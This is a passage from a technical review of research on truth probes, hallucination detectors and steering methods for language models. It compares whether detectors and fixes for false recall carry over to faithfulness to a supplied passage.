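Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on short statements such as "The salmon is a fish" and their negations. The statements covered animals, cities, chemical symbols, inventors, Spanish words and general science. To check that the probes detected something the model had learned, they replaced Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random ones and retrained the probes on the animal statements. The AUROC fell from 1.0 to between 0.50 and 0.58.

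They then applied the probes, without retraining, to three tasks in which the prompt contains a text:

- SciQ has science questions with a supporting passage. Each of 1,000 questions appeared with its right answer and with a wrong one.
- BoolQ has yes-or-no questions about a passage. They flipped some of the answers to get a balanced set of right and wrong ones.
- XSum has news articles with one-sentence summaries, half of them labelled true and half false.

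Bao and colleagues conclude that the probes generalize from factual statements to questions that come with a passage and to summaries. Accuracy generally improved when the prompt listed the possible answers or included worked examples.

This is the most direct evidence for transfer, but it doesn't show that the probes detect unfaithfulness. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness and factual correctness can differ, but they did not include texts that contradict the facts. On SciQ, a probe could detect that "oxidants" is the true answer to a chemistry question without using the passage.

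The labels on XSum are an even bigger problem. Journalists wrote the "true" summaries, and the "false" ones are summaries that Maynez and colleagues marked as hallucinated. But most of the journalists' summaries in that study also included information that wasn't in the articles, so many of the "true" summaries are unfaithful. A probe that does well on this test is more likely to be recognising true statements or human writing than faithfulness.

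Bao and colleagues also tried a probe as a filter for closed-book trivia answers, 55.3% of which were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right, a modest gain even though the task had no passage to complicate it. The probe let through nearly two-thirds of the wrong answers, and about a fifth of the answers it rejected were right.

### Which kinds of truth share a direction?

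In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes transfer between five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction and ethical judgements. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one of them also worked well on the other four. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true only relative to a story, but the model has to remember that story from its training, so the fiction results don't test faithfulness to a provided text.

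The same probes did little better than chance on two kinds of lying, with AUROCs of about 0.55. In one, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expected a false statement. A probe trained on the second kind scored about 0.28 on the ordinary truths, well below chance.

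The mistaken-expert case resembles a knowledge conflict because the prompt states an answer that contradicts the model's own, and the model follows the prompt. If probes trained on plain facts can't detect this, they may also behave unpredictably when a passage contradicts the model's memory.

However, a single probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together did about as well on each kind as the best specialised probe. Ying and colleagues argue that a general direction already existed, but training on one kind at a time had failed to find it. They propose that models contain directions at every level of generality, from those that work on all kinds of truth to those that work on only one, and that a probe trained on one dataset picks up a mixture of them.

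They also found that steering along the specialised directions strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly weakened it. A direction can therefore be useful to a monitor even if it has little influence on the model's answers.

### When truth directions look unrelated

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that models have several incompatible truth directions. They trained probes, mainly in Qwen 2.5 7B, on seven datasets covering general questions, biology, mathematics and reading comprehension. Probes transferred between similar sets of factual questions, such as TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but not between most other pairs of datasets. Most pairs of probe directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and many were close to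 perpendicular.

A probe trained on six datasets still performed poorly on the seventh. No weighted sum of the six separate directions could match a probe trained on the seventh either, which suggests that detecting failures in each new task requires something that the other tasks don't provide.

A probe trained on all seven sets, though, fell only slightly short of the specialised probes. This agrees with Ying and colleagues' result, but the two teams interpret it differently. Azizian and colleagues got about the same performance by adding up the seven separate probes, so they see the joint probe as a combination of separate detectors. Ying and colleagues see a general direction. They extracted five mutually perpendicular directions and found that each worked across all their kinds of truth, so directions can be perpendicular without being specific to one task.

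The usual cosine similarity may also be a poor measure here, because it gives equal weight to every dimension, including those along which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues used a weighted version instead:

similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A)(w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the directions of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test data, which describes how much the activations vary along each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. The directions (1, 3) and (1, −3), for example, have an ordinary cosine similarity of −0.8, so they appear almost opposed. But if the data have variance 100 along the first dimension and 1 along the second, with no correlation between them, the weighted similarity is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9) = 0.83, and the two probes rank most of the data in much the same way.

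In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer between datasets, while ordinary cosine similarity explained 56%. In Azizian and colleagues' experiments, ordinary cosine similarity explained only 35% of the variation in how much performance detectors lost in transfer. Their detectors did fail to transfer, but the small cosine similarities are not strong evidence that the underlying signals are unrelated.

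Their datasets also can't isolate the effect of providing a passage. SQuAD is clearly a reading task, but it differs from the closed-book sets in ways other than having a passage. They describe TriviaQA as both a reading task with a context and a test of factual recall.

### The layer and the instructions change the result

A truth direction can transfer to new kinds of statements at some layers of a model but not at others. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4, the probes were nearly perfect on new statements of this kind. On negated statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0 because they had partly learned to detect the word "not". Probes from the middle layers handled both kinds well, so tests at layer 7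 and layer 20 would lead to opposite conclusions about whether the direction transfers.

Task difficulty also affected transfer. A probe trained on statements that count cities in a list of two scored 0.57 on lists of five, where a specialised probe scored 0.82. Both tasks depend on knowing which country a city is in, but probes transferred poorly once longer lists required the model to keep a running count.

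In the most relevant experiment, Poulis and colleagues put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact, and the truth direction became almost perpendicular to the one they had found without the question. Prompts with passages usually include instructions too, such as to answer only from the text. A probe trained on closed-book prompts might therefore fail on them because of the instructions, even if the model represented both failures in the same way. None of these experiments supplied a passage, but a study that did could control for this by using the same instructions with and without the passage.

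### Adding a passage rotates the truth direction

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured what a passage itself does to the representation of truth. For each statement, they had four models, with 3 to 12 billion parameters, write a completion that supported the statement and one that refuted it. They subtracted the activations for the false completion from those for the true one to get a truth vector. They did this with and without a passage and calculated the angle between the two vectors:

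θ = arccos[(v_with · v_without) / (‖v_with‖ ‖v_without‖)]

An angle of 0° means the passage left the direction unchanged. At 60°, a probe pointing along the old vector would detect half of the new vector's length, and at 90° it would detect none of it.

The vectors were almost perpendicular in the early layers and then became much more closely aligned. The angle between them was smallest, though never zero, around layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and around layers 20 to 25 in the two smaller models. After that, it stayed level or grew again, depending on the dataset. A closed-book probe should therefore be most likely to transfer if it uses the middle layers.

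Passages that contradicted the model's memory rotated the vectors more than passages that agreed with it. In Llama's last layer, a conflicting passage rotated the vector 13° to 22° further than several kinds of random text did. An agreeing passage rotated it at most 2.5° further than random text, and in some comparisons up to 10° less. This is a problem for using a single detector, because the rotation is largest in knowledge conflicts, where an unfaithful answer is most likely to look like correct recall.

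These angles probably overstate the problem. Adarsh and colleagues calculated an angle for each statement and then averaged them, so each angle includes what is specific to that statement. A probe uses a direction common to many statements, which may rotate less. Adarsh and colleagues also found no consistent link between the angles and the probabilities the model gave to "True" and "False".

### Detectors fail between sets of passages too

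In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) applied detectors trained or tuned on RAGTruth to answers about SQuAD passages, and several did not work. Their failure on a different set of passages suggests that the presence of a passage is not the main obstacle. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-2 7B. SAPLMA is a small neural network trained on activations.

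| Detector | On RAGTruth | Moved to SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | 0.732 | 0.516 |
| Linear probe | 0.795 | 0.514 |
| Random forest | 0.699 | 0.503 |
| SAPLMA | 0.749 | 0.552 |
| SAE features | 0.711 | 0.485 |

Some of the apparent success on RAGTruth comes from recognizing the task rather than detecting unfaithfulness. RAGTruth combines three tasks: answering questions, summarizing news, and describing a business from structured data. The models make far more errors in the descriptions. On the test set for Llama-2 7B, about 82% of the descriptions contain errors, compared with about 35% of the answers and summaries.

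Dubanowska and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags every description and nothing else. For a yes-or-no rule, AUROC is the average of the share of errors it flags and the share of correct responses it leaves unflagged. These shares were 54% and 88%, which gives 0.71. The token version of ReDeEP, which measures the contributions of copying heads and MLP sublayers, scored 0.73. Within individual tasks, ReDeEP scored 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and only 0.40 on descriptions. The structured data are also easy to recognise, since a linear probe identified the task from the activations with perfect accuracy.

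This weakens ReDeEP's evidence for an imbalance between copying and memory. It is also a second reason for caution about failed transfer, because a detector that has mostly learned to recognise a type of task will fail on any new dataset, with or without passages.

Dubanowska and colleagues conclude that detectors cannot currently generalize beyond their training data, which seems too strong. They chose the layers and settings that did best on RAGTruth as a whole, where recognising the task helps most, so they may have selected detectors that transfer especially badly. Probes that read the finished text with a separate model have since done considerably better.

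### Observer models check the text against the passage

An observer is a language model that reads a passage and a finished answer but writes nothing. A probe on the observer's activations predicts whether the passage supports the answer. The model that wrote the answer, called the generator, can be a commercial system whose activations nobody outside the company can see.

O'Neill, Chalnev and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Direction of Truth*, trained a linear probe on the observer's residual stream at the final full stop. With Gemma 2 9B as the observer, the probe separated supported from unsupported sentences in two sets of news summaries with F1 scores of 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The probe lost very little accuracy when trained on one set and tested on the other, whereas a detector based on overlapping words fell from 0.78 to 0.42.

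The probe's F1 was about 0.75 on stories with a logical contradiction, such as a bald man going for a haircut. The news sentences may have been easier because the unsupported ones were written by another language model that was told to invent a detail, which could leave a recognisable style.

O'Neill and colleagues also ran the probe on a million pieces of ordinary text. The passages it rated least like hallucinations were consistently repetitive, with features such as quoted messages and formulaic phrases. A sentence that repeats its source is usually supported by it, so the probe may partly detect whether text has appeared before. That would help with checking a summary but not a closed-book answer, which has no source to repeat. They leave open whether the direction applies to claims that add unverifiable information from outside the source.

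Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, tested the idea on 2,700 RAGTruth responses by six generators. They averaged the observer's middle-layer vectors over the words of the response, compressed the average to 512 numbers and trained a linear classifier on 15,090 labelled examples. With four observers of 3 to 14 billion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.879 to 0.894. It was also well above chance within each task:

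| Task | AUROC across the four observers |
|---|---|
| Descriptions from data | 0.861–0.880 |
| Questions | 0.858–0.870 |
| Summaries | 0.770–0.838 |

Leaving one generator out of the training data lowered the probe's performance by at most about 0.02. The probe therefore doesn't need information about the internal state of the model that wrote the answer. An observer would give "Brazil" the same score whether the generator copied it confidently from the altered passage or guessed it by luck. The probe's success shows that a language model can recognise an unsupported claim when it reads one, but not that the generator detected the problem as it wrote, or that unfaithful answers and false recall have a common source.

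The information is hard to get by asking the same observers directly. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked them whether the response contained anything unsupported, the AUROC was only 0.418 to 0.728. They used a single untuned prompt, so better wording could narrow the gap.

### The closest direct test

Rathmayr and colleagues also trained observer probes on closed-book questions, with answers labelled right or wrong by their overlap with a reference answer, and then applied the probes to RAGTruth. This is close to the test that the developer with the trivia labels would want.

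| Observer | Trained on closed-book answers | Trained on RAGTruth |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.642 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.723 | 0.884 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.662 | 0.894 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.706 | 0.888 |

The closed-book probes did much worse despite having 6 to 28 times as much training data. Some of the gap comes from differences in setup, since these probes used different layers, a less precise version of the observer and no compression. The gap shrinks to between 0.08 and 0.21 when the comparison is with uncompressed RAGTruth probes.

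The scores in the middle column may also reflect response length and task type more than errors. Response length alone gives an AUROC of 0.664 on these responses. Descriptions again have the highest error rate, 64.3% compared with 34.9% for all responses. By the same arithmetic as before, a rule that flags every description would score about 0.72. Three of the four closed-book probes did worse than that, and the fourth did about as well. The probes may still have detected errors within each task, but the pooled scores can't show whether they did.

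The experiment is also better evidence about observers than about generators. A closed-book probe on an observer detects whether an answer fits what the observer remembers, while RAGTruth tests whether a response fits the provided text. To find out whether the two failures share a signal in the model that produces them, researchers would have to train and test a probe on that model's own activations, using the same questions in both settings and some passages that contradict its memory.

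### How detectors compare when trained for each task

Another approach is to accept poor transfer and train a detector for each kind of task. *OpenHalDet*, a benchmark by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), compares 16 detectors on 17 datasets under the same conditions. Detectors that need training are trained on part of the dataset they are tested on, so the results show how well the same method works in different settings, not how well a trained detector transfers between them.

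The table gives the AUROC of five detectors. SAPLMA and MIND both use activations, but MIND doesn't need labelled errors. Perplexity measures how low a probability the model gave its own words. In self-evaluation, the model judges whether its answer is true. SelfCheckGPT compares the answer with other answers to the same question. "Questions" is the average score over eight datasets, some with passages and some without, and "Documents" is the score on RAGTruth.

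| Detector | Llama 3.1 8B: questions | Documents | Summaries | Qwen3 8B: questions | Documents | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| MIND | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Perplexity | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Self-evaluation | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

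All five perform poorly on summaries, which were also the hardest task for the grounding probes. A summary contains many claims, and one small error makes the whole response count as wrong.

A developer who picks a detector from its results on questions could easily end up with the wrong one for documents. With Qwen3 8B, self-evaluation did slightly better than MIND on questions but was close to guessing on documents, where MIND was the best of the five methods. With Llama 3.1 8B, MIND did better than self-evaluation on questions and worse on documents.

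### One detector, two, or one trained on both?

The easiest monitor to build is a single detector trained on whichever failure is easier to label. If it is a linear probe on the generator's own activations, it adds almost no computation at run time. But it performs poorly on the other failure, and making up for that with a cautious threshold means rejecting many right answers. Azizian and colleagues tested ways of setting the threshold for probes trained on six tasks and applied to a seventh, aiming to accept no more than 30% of wrong answers. An ordinary threshold accepted 34% of them on average, and at least 69% in the worst fifth of cases. The most cautious method cut the average to 9%, but it accepted only 24% of the right answers.

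Two specialised detectors need two sets of labels, but choosing between them is easy. A system can use an observer when the prompt includes a passage and a probe on the generator's activations when it doesn't. In Rathmayr and colleagues' tests, the observers took between 60 and 198 milliseconds per response on a data-centre chip. Averaging the largest observer's score with that of a detector trained to mark unsupported words raised the AUROC from 0.894 to 0.924, but required running another model.

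Running both detectors can make sense when the prompt includes a passage. For a question about a contract, only support in the text matters, but someone searching the web probably also wants to know that "Brazil" is false, even though it matches the page. Separate scores show which problem an answer has, but running both detectors causes more false alarms. If each wrongly flags 10% of good answers, independently of the other, together they flag 19%.

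A single detector trained on both failures is simpler to run than two separate ones and may lose little accuracy, judging by the joint probes of Ying and colleagues and of Azizian and colleagues. It still needs labels for both failures, including a rule for labeling cases where the passage conflicts with the facts. If the goal is faithfulness, the detector has to accept "Ukraine" when there is no passage and flag it when the passage says "Brazil". It can't learn this distinction from training data without such conflicts. There is also no reason to expect it to work on a third kind of error.

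Whichever design a developer chooses, each setting is likely to need its own threshold. If a detector catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 15% of correct answers, about 74% of its warnings are right when 35% of answers are wrong, but only 37% are right when 10% of answers are wrong. Rathmayr and colleagues saw a similar effect with a fixed threshold. Their best probe had an F1 of 0.763 overall but only about 0.40 on responses from GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which made errors about 10% of the time.

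On current evidence, two detectors are safer than one. The hardest case for them is when a retrieved page is wrong and the model reports it faithfully. The observer will accept the answer because it matches the page, so the system depends on the false-statement detector to catch the error. But the conflicting page may have rotated the direction that this detector uses.

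## Does steering or decoding against one failure help or harm the other?

Decoding methods adjust the scores of candidate tokens, and steering methods edit activations. Both change the answer while the model runs, whereas a detector only flags an error. Most of these methods target either false recall or unfaithfulness to a provided text, so researchers can check how each one affects the other failure.

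Methods that make answers more truthful tend to make models follow a contradicting passage less. Steering a model towards the passage barely changes its closed-book accuracy, but irrelevant text then misleads the model much more easily. The SPACE method improved scores for both truthfulness and faithfulness, but its faithfulness test doesn't measure whether a model sticks to a passage, and a joint improvement is weak evidence of a common cause.

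### Context-aware decoding

Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, proposed context-aware decoding (CAD) to make models rely more on a supplied text. For each token it writes, the model runs once with the passage and once without it. CAD then combines the two logits of every candidate:

adjusted logit = (1 + α) × (logit with passage) − α × (logit without passage)

This is the ordinary logit plus α times the difference the passage makes. The table shows this calculation for the altered passage about Brazil, with invented logits and only two candidates.

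| | With passage | Without passage | CAD, α = 0.5 | CAD, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ukraine" | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Brazil" | 9 | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Probability of "Brazil" | 27% | 0.1% | 88% | 99% |

The passage raises the logit of "Brazil" by 6 points, which isn't quite enough to overtake "Ukraine". CAD amplifies the rise, so "Brazil" wins.

On the contradicting passages of NQSwap, CAD with α = 1 increased the accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model from 9.6% to 37.7%. When the passages were accurate, so that the faithful answer was also the true one, CAD raised accuracy from 23.8% to 34.0%. The exceptions were two FLAN-T5 models, which lost 1.5 and 3 percentage points on the accurate passages. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the models' earlier training on the same dataset.

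CAD cannot reduce false recall on a closed-book question, because without a passage the two runs are identical and the formula returns the ordinary logit. It also does not check whether a passage is right or relevant. If the lines about the Ramayana raise the logit of "India", CAD amplifies that rise as well.

Researchers are still revising the method. Tao and Agrawal's *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) is a variant meant to prevent regressions, and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026) is another.

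### Contrasting layers and editing a truth space

DoLa, short for "decoding by contrasting layers", is a method from 2023 that targets false recall. It assumes that factual knowledge affects the prediction mostly in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises late is more likely to be right. It applies the logit lens to several earlier layers and picks the one whose predictions differ most from the final layer's. It then scores each plausible token by

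score = log (final probability / earlier probability)

Suppose that, on the closed-book question about Belarus and Romania, the probability of "Moldova" rises from 0.40 in the earlier layer to 0.45 in the last, and that of "Ukraine" rises from 0.10 to 0.40. Ordinary decoding gives "Moldova", but DoLa gives "Ukraine" because its probability has quadrupled. DoLa considers only plausible tokens because otherwise a token that rises from one in a million to one in ten thousand would win.

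Late layers aren't always a good guide to the truth, though. When a model has retrieved the right fact but its upper attention layers select a competing answer, DoLa could amplify that answer. DoLa's formula also doesn't distinguish between answers from memory and answers from a passage. Minder and colleagues found that the answer from a provided text also gains most of its probability in late layers, so DoLa might promote "Brazil" as readily as an answer from memory.

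*TruthX* (Zhang, Yu and Feng, 2024) edits a model's activations as it writes. The method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an activation into a shorter code and then reconstructs it. This autoencoder produces two codes, one for the meaning of the text and one for its truthfulness. Contrastive training pulls the truthfulness codes of true answers together and pushes them away from those of false answers, which gives a direction from false to true. TruthX shifts the model's activations along this direction.

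TruthX improved 13 models by an average of 20% on TruthfulQA, a set of questions, such as what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, that invite common misconceptions. A wrong answer often reflects a falsehood the model has learned, so the test is less informative about errors on obscure facts that a model never learned.

### Truthfulness repairs make models follow contradicting text less

*Is Factuality Enhancement a Free Lunch for LLMs?* (Bi, Liu et al., 2025) measured both failures before and after applying methods that target false recall, including DoLa, TruthX, inference-time intervention (ITI) and ICD. ITI adds a vector for truthfulness to selected attention heads. ICD contrasts the model with a version induced to hallucinate.

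The faithfulness test uses prompts that contain false facts, followed by questions that depend on them. One prompt says that Stan Lee created the television show *WWE Velocity* and that the official language of the United States is German. The question asks for the official language of the country where the spouse of the show's creator is a citizen. A model that follows the prompt should answer "German".

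The table shows their results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The TruthfulQA column is the share of probability the model assigns to true answers, and FActScore checks the individual facts in longer responses. "Conflict" is accuracy on the questions with false facts after three worked examples. In the last column, the model splits each of those questions into simpler ones.

| Method | TruthfulQA | FActScore | Conflict | Conflict, split into steps |
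|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.6 | 63.8 | 68.5 | 54.5 |
| DoLa | 60.8 | 61.3 | 52.3 | 39.4 |
| ICD | 69.1 | 66.3 | 50.1 | 29.8 |
| ITI | 54.7 | 62.4 | 51.9 | 31.5 |
| TruthX | 73.9 | 65.3 | 26.7 | 22.6 |

All four methods made the model follow the false facts less. TruthX had the largest gain on TruthfulQA and the largest loss of faithfulness, but it improved FActScore by only 1.5 points. Much of its benefit may therefore be specific to questions about misconceptions.

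Step-by-step reasoning raised the unmodified model's accuracy on the conflicts from 81.3% to 82.5% when the model had ten worked examples, but it lowered the accuracy of all four modified versions. Bi and colleagues suggest that the modified models recall more stored facts as they reason, and that these facts override those in the prompt.

In conflicts, the facts in the prompt are false, so a repair that makes the model fully truthful should lower its accuracy score. A fall in this score therefore isn't necessarily a malfunction. Silencing H-neurons also makes answers in such conflicts more truthful but less faithful to the prompt, as does steering towards memory with the signed control that Lou and colleagues used.

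Bi and colleagues' internal measurements suggest that the repairs shift the models towards memory, rather than damaging their ability to combine several facts. In the modified models, the logits of tokens for the new facts fell, while those for the memorized facts rose. The losses also persisted when the model took the questions one step at a time, though it still had to follow a fairly complicated procedure.

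The result for DoLa may not hold for simpler conflicts. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested DoLa on Llama 3 8B with the single-step questions of NQSwap. The share of answers from the passage rose from 42.7% to 44.3%, and the share from memory fell from 26.6% to 25.5%. Both changes are well within the variation between runs. CAD raised the share of passage answers to 65.7% in the same test. DoLa may mainly disrupt longer chains of reasoning, or it may affect the older chat model differently.

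### SPACE: one edit for both failures

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) make the most direct claim that a single intervention can repair both failures. Their preprint, *Two Birds with One Stone*, later appeared at NeurIPS as *One SPACE to Rule Them All*. They argue that existing methods improve truthfulness at the expense of faithfulness, or the reverse, because each edits its own region of activation space. Their method, SPACE, tries to edit a region that the two share.

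For truthfulness it uses TruthfulQA. For faithfulness it uses the Penn Discourse Treebank (PDTB), a collection of texts in which annotators have marked how statements relate to each other. The method has four steps:

1. Give the model each question with a right answer and with a wrong one, and record the output of every attention head.
2. Train several probes per head to separate right from wrong, with a penalty that keeps the probes' directions close to perpendicular. List the heads with the best probes for each dataset, and keep only those on both lists.
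3. Cluster the activations from each dataset separately. Treat activations in the overlap between truthfulness clusters and faithfulness clusters as positive examples and the rest as negative, and learn a direction from the negative towards the positive ones.
4. While the model runs, add α × (sum of s_h θ_h) to each layer's output, where θ_h is the direction for head h and s_h is how much that head's activations vary along it.

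The table gives the preprint's results for Llama 2 7B Chat. The PDTB score is the product of three measures of how well and how consistently the model understands relations in a text. The first TruthfulQA score is the product of the two columns to its right.

| Method | PDTB | TruthfulQA, true × informative | True | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 | 57.6 | 66.9 | 86.1 |
| CAD | 20.0 | 54.2 | 69.0 | 78.5 |
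| DoLa | 15.9 | 59.2 | 67.6 | 87.5 |
| TruthX | 5.8 | 63.6 | 70.8 | 89.7 |
| SPACE | 26.1 | 67.1 | 71.2 | 94.2 |

SPACE was the only one of these methods to improve both main scores. It also did so in five other models, with gains of about 2 to 18 points on PDTB and 3 to 21 on TruthfulQA. Wang and colleagues trained it on a fifth of the data from the two benchmarks and tested it on the rest, so the results don't show how well the edit works on other kinds of questions.

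The apparent trade-off is less clear when the TruthfulQA score is split into its parts. CAD slightly increased the share of true answers, and its combined score fell only because the answers became less informative, which isn't false recall. In Qwen2 7B, however, CAD lowered the share of true answers from 77.7% to 74.0%. These results are also odd because CAD does nothing on a question with no passage. Some other part of the prompt must have served as the text to emphasize, and Wang and colleagues don't specify which.

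More than half of SPACE's gain on TruthfulQA likewise comes from more informative answers. The share of true answers rose by 4.3 points, only slightly more than with TruthX.

Scores of this kind depend heavily on the judge. The unmodified Llama 2 7B Chat scored 57.6 when Wang and colleagues used two fine-tuned Llama models to mark its answers, and 1.8 when Zhan and colleagues used GPT-5 mini. Comparing scores within one study can still be useful, but an absolute score is weak evidence of how often a model is wrong.

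### Does SPACE reveal a shared region?

Wang and colleagues offer a proof that the factual and faithful regions of activation space must overlap. It assumes that each region is convex, so that a straight line between any two points in a region stays inside it. It also assumes that for any factual activation v, any faithful activation u and any λ from 0 to 1, the mixture

w = λv + (1 − λ)u

lies in both regions. They then suppose that the regions don't overlap, and derive a contradiction.

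The second assumption contains the conclusion, since it says that the mixtures lie in the overlap. It also implies the much stronger claim that the two regions are identical, which would leave no separate regions for single-purpose methods to edit. With λ = 1 the mixture is v, so every factual activation must also be faithful, and with λ = 0 it is u, so every faithful activation must also be factual.

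Convexity alone doesn't guarantee any overlap. On a number line, the intervals from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 are both convex, but the midpoint between 1 and 2 lies in neither. The proof doesn't show whether activations behave differently, so that has to be tested.

Wang and colleagues edited the heads whose probes were accurate on both datasets. Performance fell substantially when they instead edited every head whose probe was accurate on at least one dataset. It also fell when they replaced the learned directions with random ones. So the choice of heads and directions matters for the two benchmarks.

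It is less clear that these heads represent truthfulness. Zhan and colleagues compared the 48 heads that ITI selected for truthfulness in Qwen2.5 7B with the 48 that their own method selected, and found minimal overlap. If two selection methods disagree this much, the overlap between SPACE's two lists may partly reflect how SPACE ranks heads. A head could also support good probes on both datasets because it carries a lot of general information about the text.

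A bigger problem is that PDTB tests whether a model understands how the parts of a text relate, which doesn't guarantee that its answers will be faithful to the text. If a text says that a shop closed early because it had sold out, a discourse test might ask whether selling out was the reason for closing. A model has to understand the text to answer, so the test has some relevance to faithfulness. But a model can understand "because" and still answer "Ukraine" after reading that the country is Brazil, or understand a contract and still invent a clause.

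PDTB has one advantage over the questions with false facts, because understanding a discourse relation rarely requires a model to say something false about the world. Truth and faithfulness therefore shouldn't conflict. TruthX still cut the score from 17.4 to 5.8, which suggests that it harmed reading comprehension, though not necessarily faithfulness. The score is the product of three components, and most of the fall came from one of them, which dropped from 27.1 to 9.6 while the others hardly changed.

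Even a convincing improvement in both failures wouldn't show that they share a cause. SPACE's training uses both datasets, so it could combine two unrelated repairs, each of which helps with only one failure.

### Steering towards the passage leaves recall mostly intact

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ran nearly the reverse of Bi and colleagues' experiment. They steered models to follow passages that contradict the models' memory, then measured two abilities that the steering should preserve: answering the same kind of question without a passage, and answering it with an irrelevant one.

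For instance, one question asks who won the 1994 US college basketball championship. The original answer is the Arkansas Razorbacks. The contradicting passage says the Duke Blue Devils won in 1994, and the irrelevant one says the Kentucky Wildcats won in 1996.

They compared five methods. The difference of averages and the linear probe both derive a vector from activations for faithful and unfaithful answers. The supervised vector is trained to make the desired answers more likely, and ReFT-r1 combines that training objective with a probe. Partial orthogonalization takes a direction for the target behaviour, removes the part that overlaps with a behaviour to preserve, and deletes the resulting direction from the activations.

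The first row of the table gives accuracy without steering, in percent, and the other rows give the change in percentage points. The desired answer is the passage's answer in the setting with a contradicting passage, and the original answer in the other two settings.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: contradicting | No passage | Irrelevant | Qwen2.5 7B: contradicting | No passage | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
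| No steering | 35 | 49 | 46 | 55 | 42 | 25 |
| Difference of averages | +17 | −1 | −21 | +25 | −2 | −21 |
| Linear probe | +17 | −1 | −25 | +27 | −3 | −21 |
| Supervised vector | +22 | +3 | −25 | +21 | +5 | −17 |
| ReFT-r1 | +22 | −6 | −25 | +26 | +5 | −24 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +20 | −3 | −22 | +25 | +5 | −20 |

Every method made the models more faithful to the provided text when it conflicted with the facts they recalled, and none changed closed-book accuracy by more than 6 points. In two smaller models, it fell by at most 7 points. Steering against unfaithfulness therefore doesn't seem to cause much false recall, but it doesn't eliminate false recall either.

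Some of this stability is by design, because Goyal and Daumé included closed-book questions with their original answers in the training examples and chose the steering strength to balance the two goals. The closed-book test is also narrow. The supervised vector slightly improved Llama's accuracy on it but cut Llama's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 55% to 28%.

The losses with irrelevant passages are much larger. Qwen's accuracy fell from 25% to between 1% and 8%, even though it could still answer about as many questions as before when it saw no passage. The steered model still had the knowledge but no longer used it when the prompt included an irrelevant passage. This fits evidence from Lou and colleagues that such a direction may largely track whether there is any text to consult.

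If the steered model answers "Kentucky Wildcats", it makes both kinds of error, because the answer is false and the passage, which concerns a different year, doesn't support it. Steering can therefore increase one form of unfaithfulness while reducing another. But Goyal and Daumé's score counts only matches with the original answer, so it also penalizes a model for saying that the passage doesn't contain the answer. That response would be right for a user who wants answers only from the text.

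### Evidence from a smaller intervention

Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, also tested steering towards a text, mainly in a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. They took cases where the text conflicted with the model's memory, and subtracted the average activations when the model followed its memory from the average when it followed the text. Adding this direction at one layer raised the share of answers from the text to 56.9%, compared with 46.0% for a random vector of the same length. Closed-book accuracy changed little.

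Gupta and Gupta also point out that such experiments can mislead if they ignore answers that match neither source, as studies of conflicts often do. Suppose a model gives 40 answers from the text, 40 from memory and 20 others, so that 50% of the counted answers follow the text. An intervention that turns 30 of the memory answers into answers that match neither source would raise this figure to 80% without producing any more answers from the text. Gupta and Gupta found that problems of this kind changed one of their estimates by a factor of four, so they fixed the set of questions before intervening and counted every answer.

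Removing attention heads separated conflicts from recall more sharply than steering did. Removing the heads that mattered most in conflicts reversed the model's preference in 84.3% of conflicts but in only 0.8% of cases on a matched recall task. None of the eight most important heads for conflicts was among the eight most important for recall.

The separation was less complete in the other direction. Removing the recall heads lowered the margin between the two answers by 6.79 logits on the recall task and by 1.90 on conflicts. Kahardipraja and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry, perhaps because the larger groups of heads they removed included many that interpret the question. Both results are consistent with recall and reading using mostly different heads but not being fully independent.

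### What a side effect reveals about the mechanism

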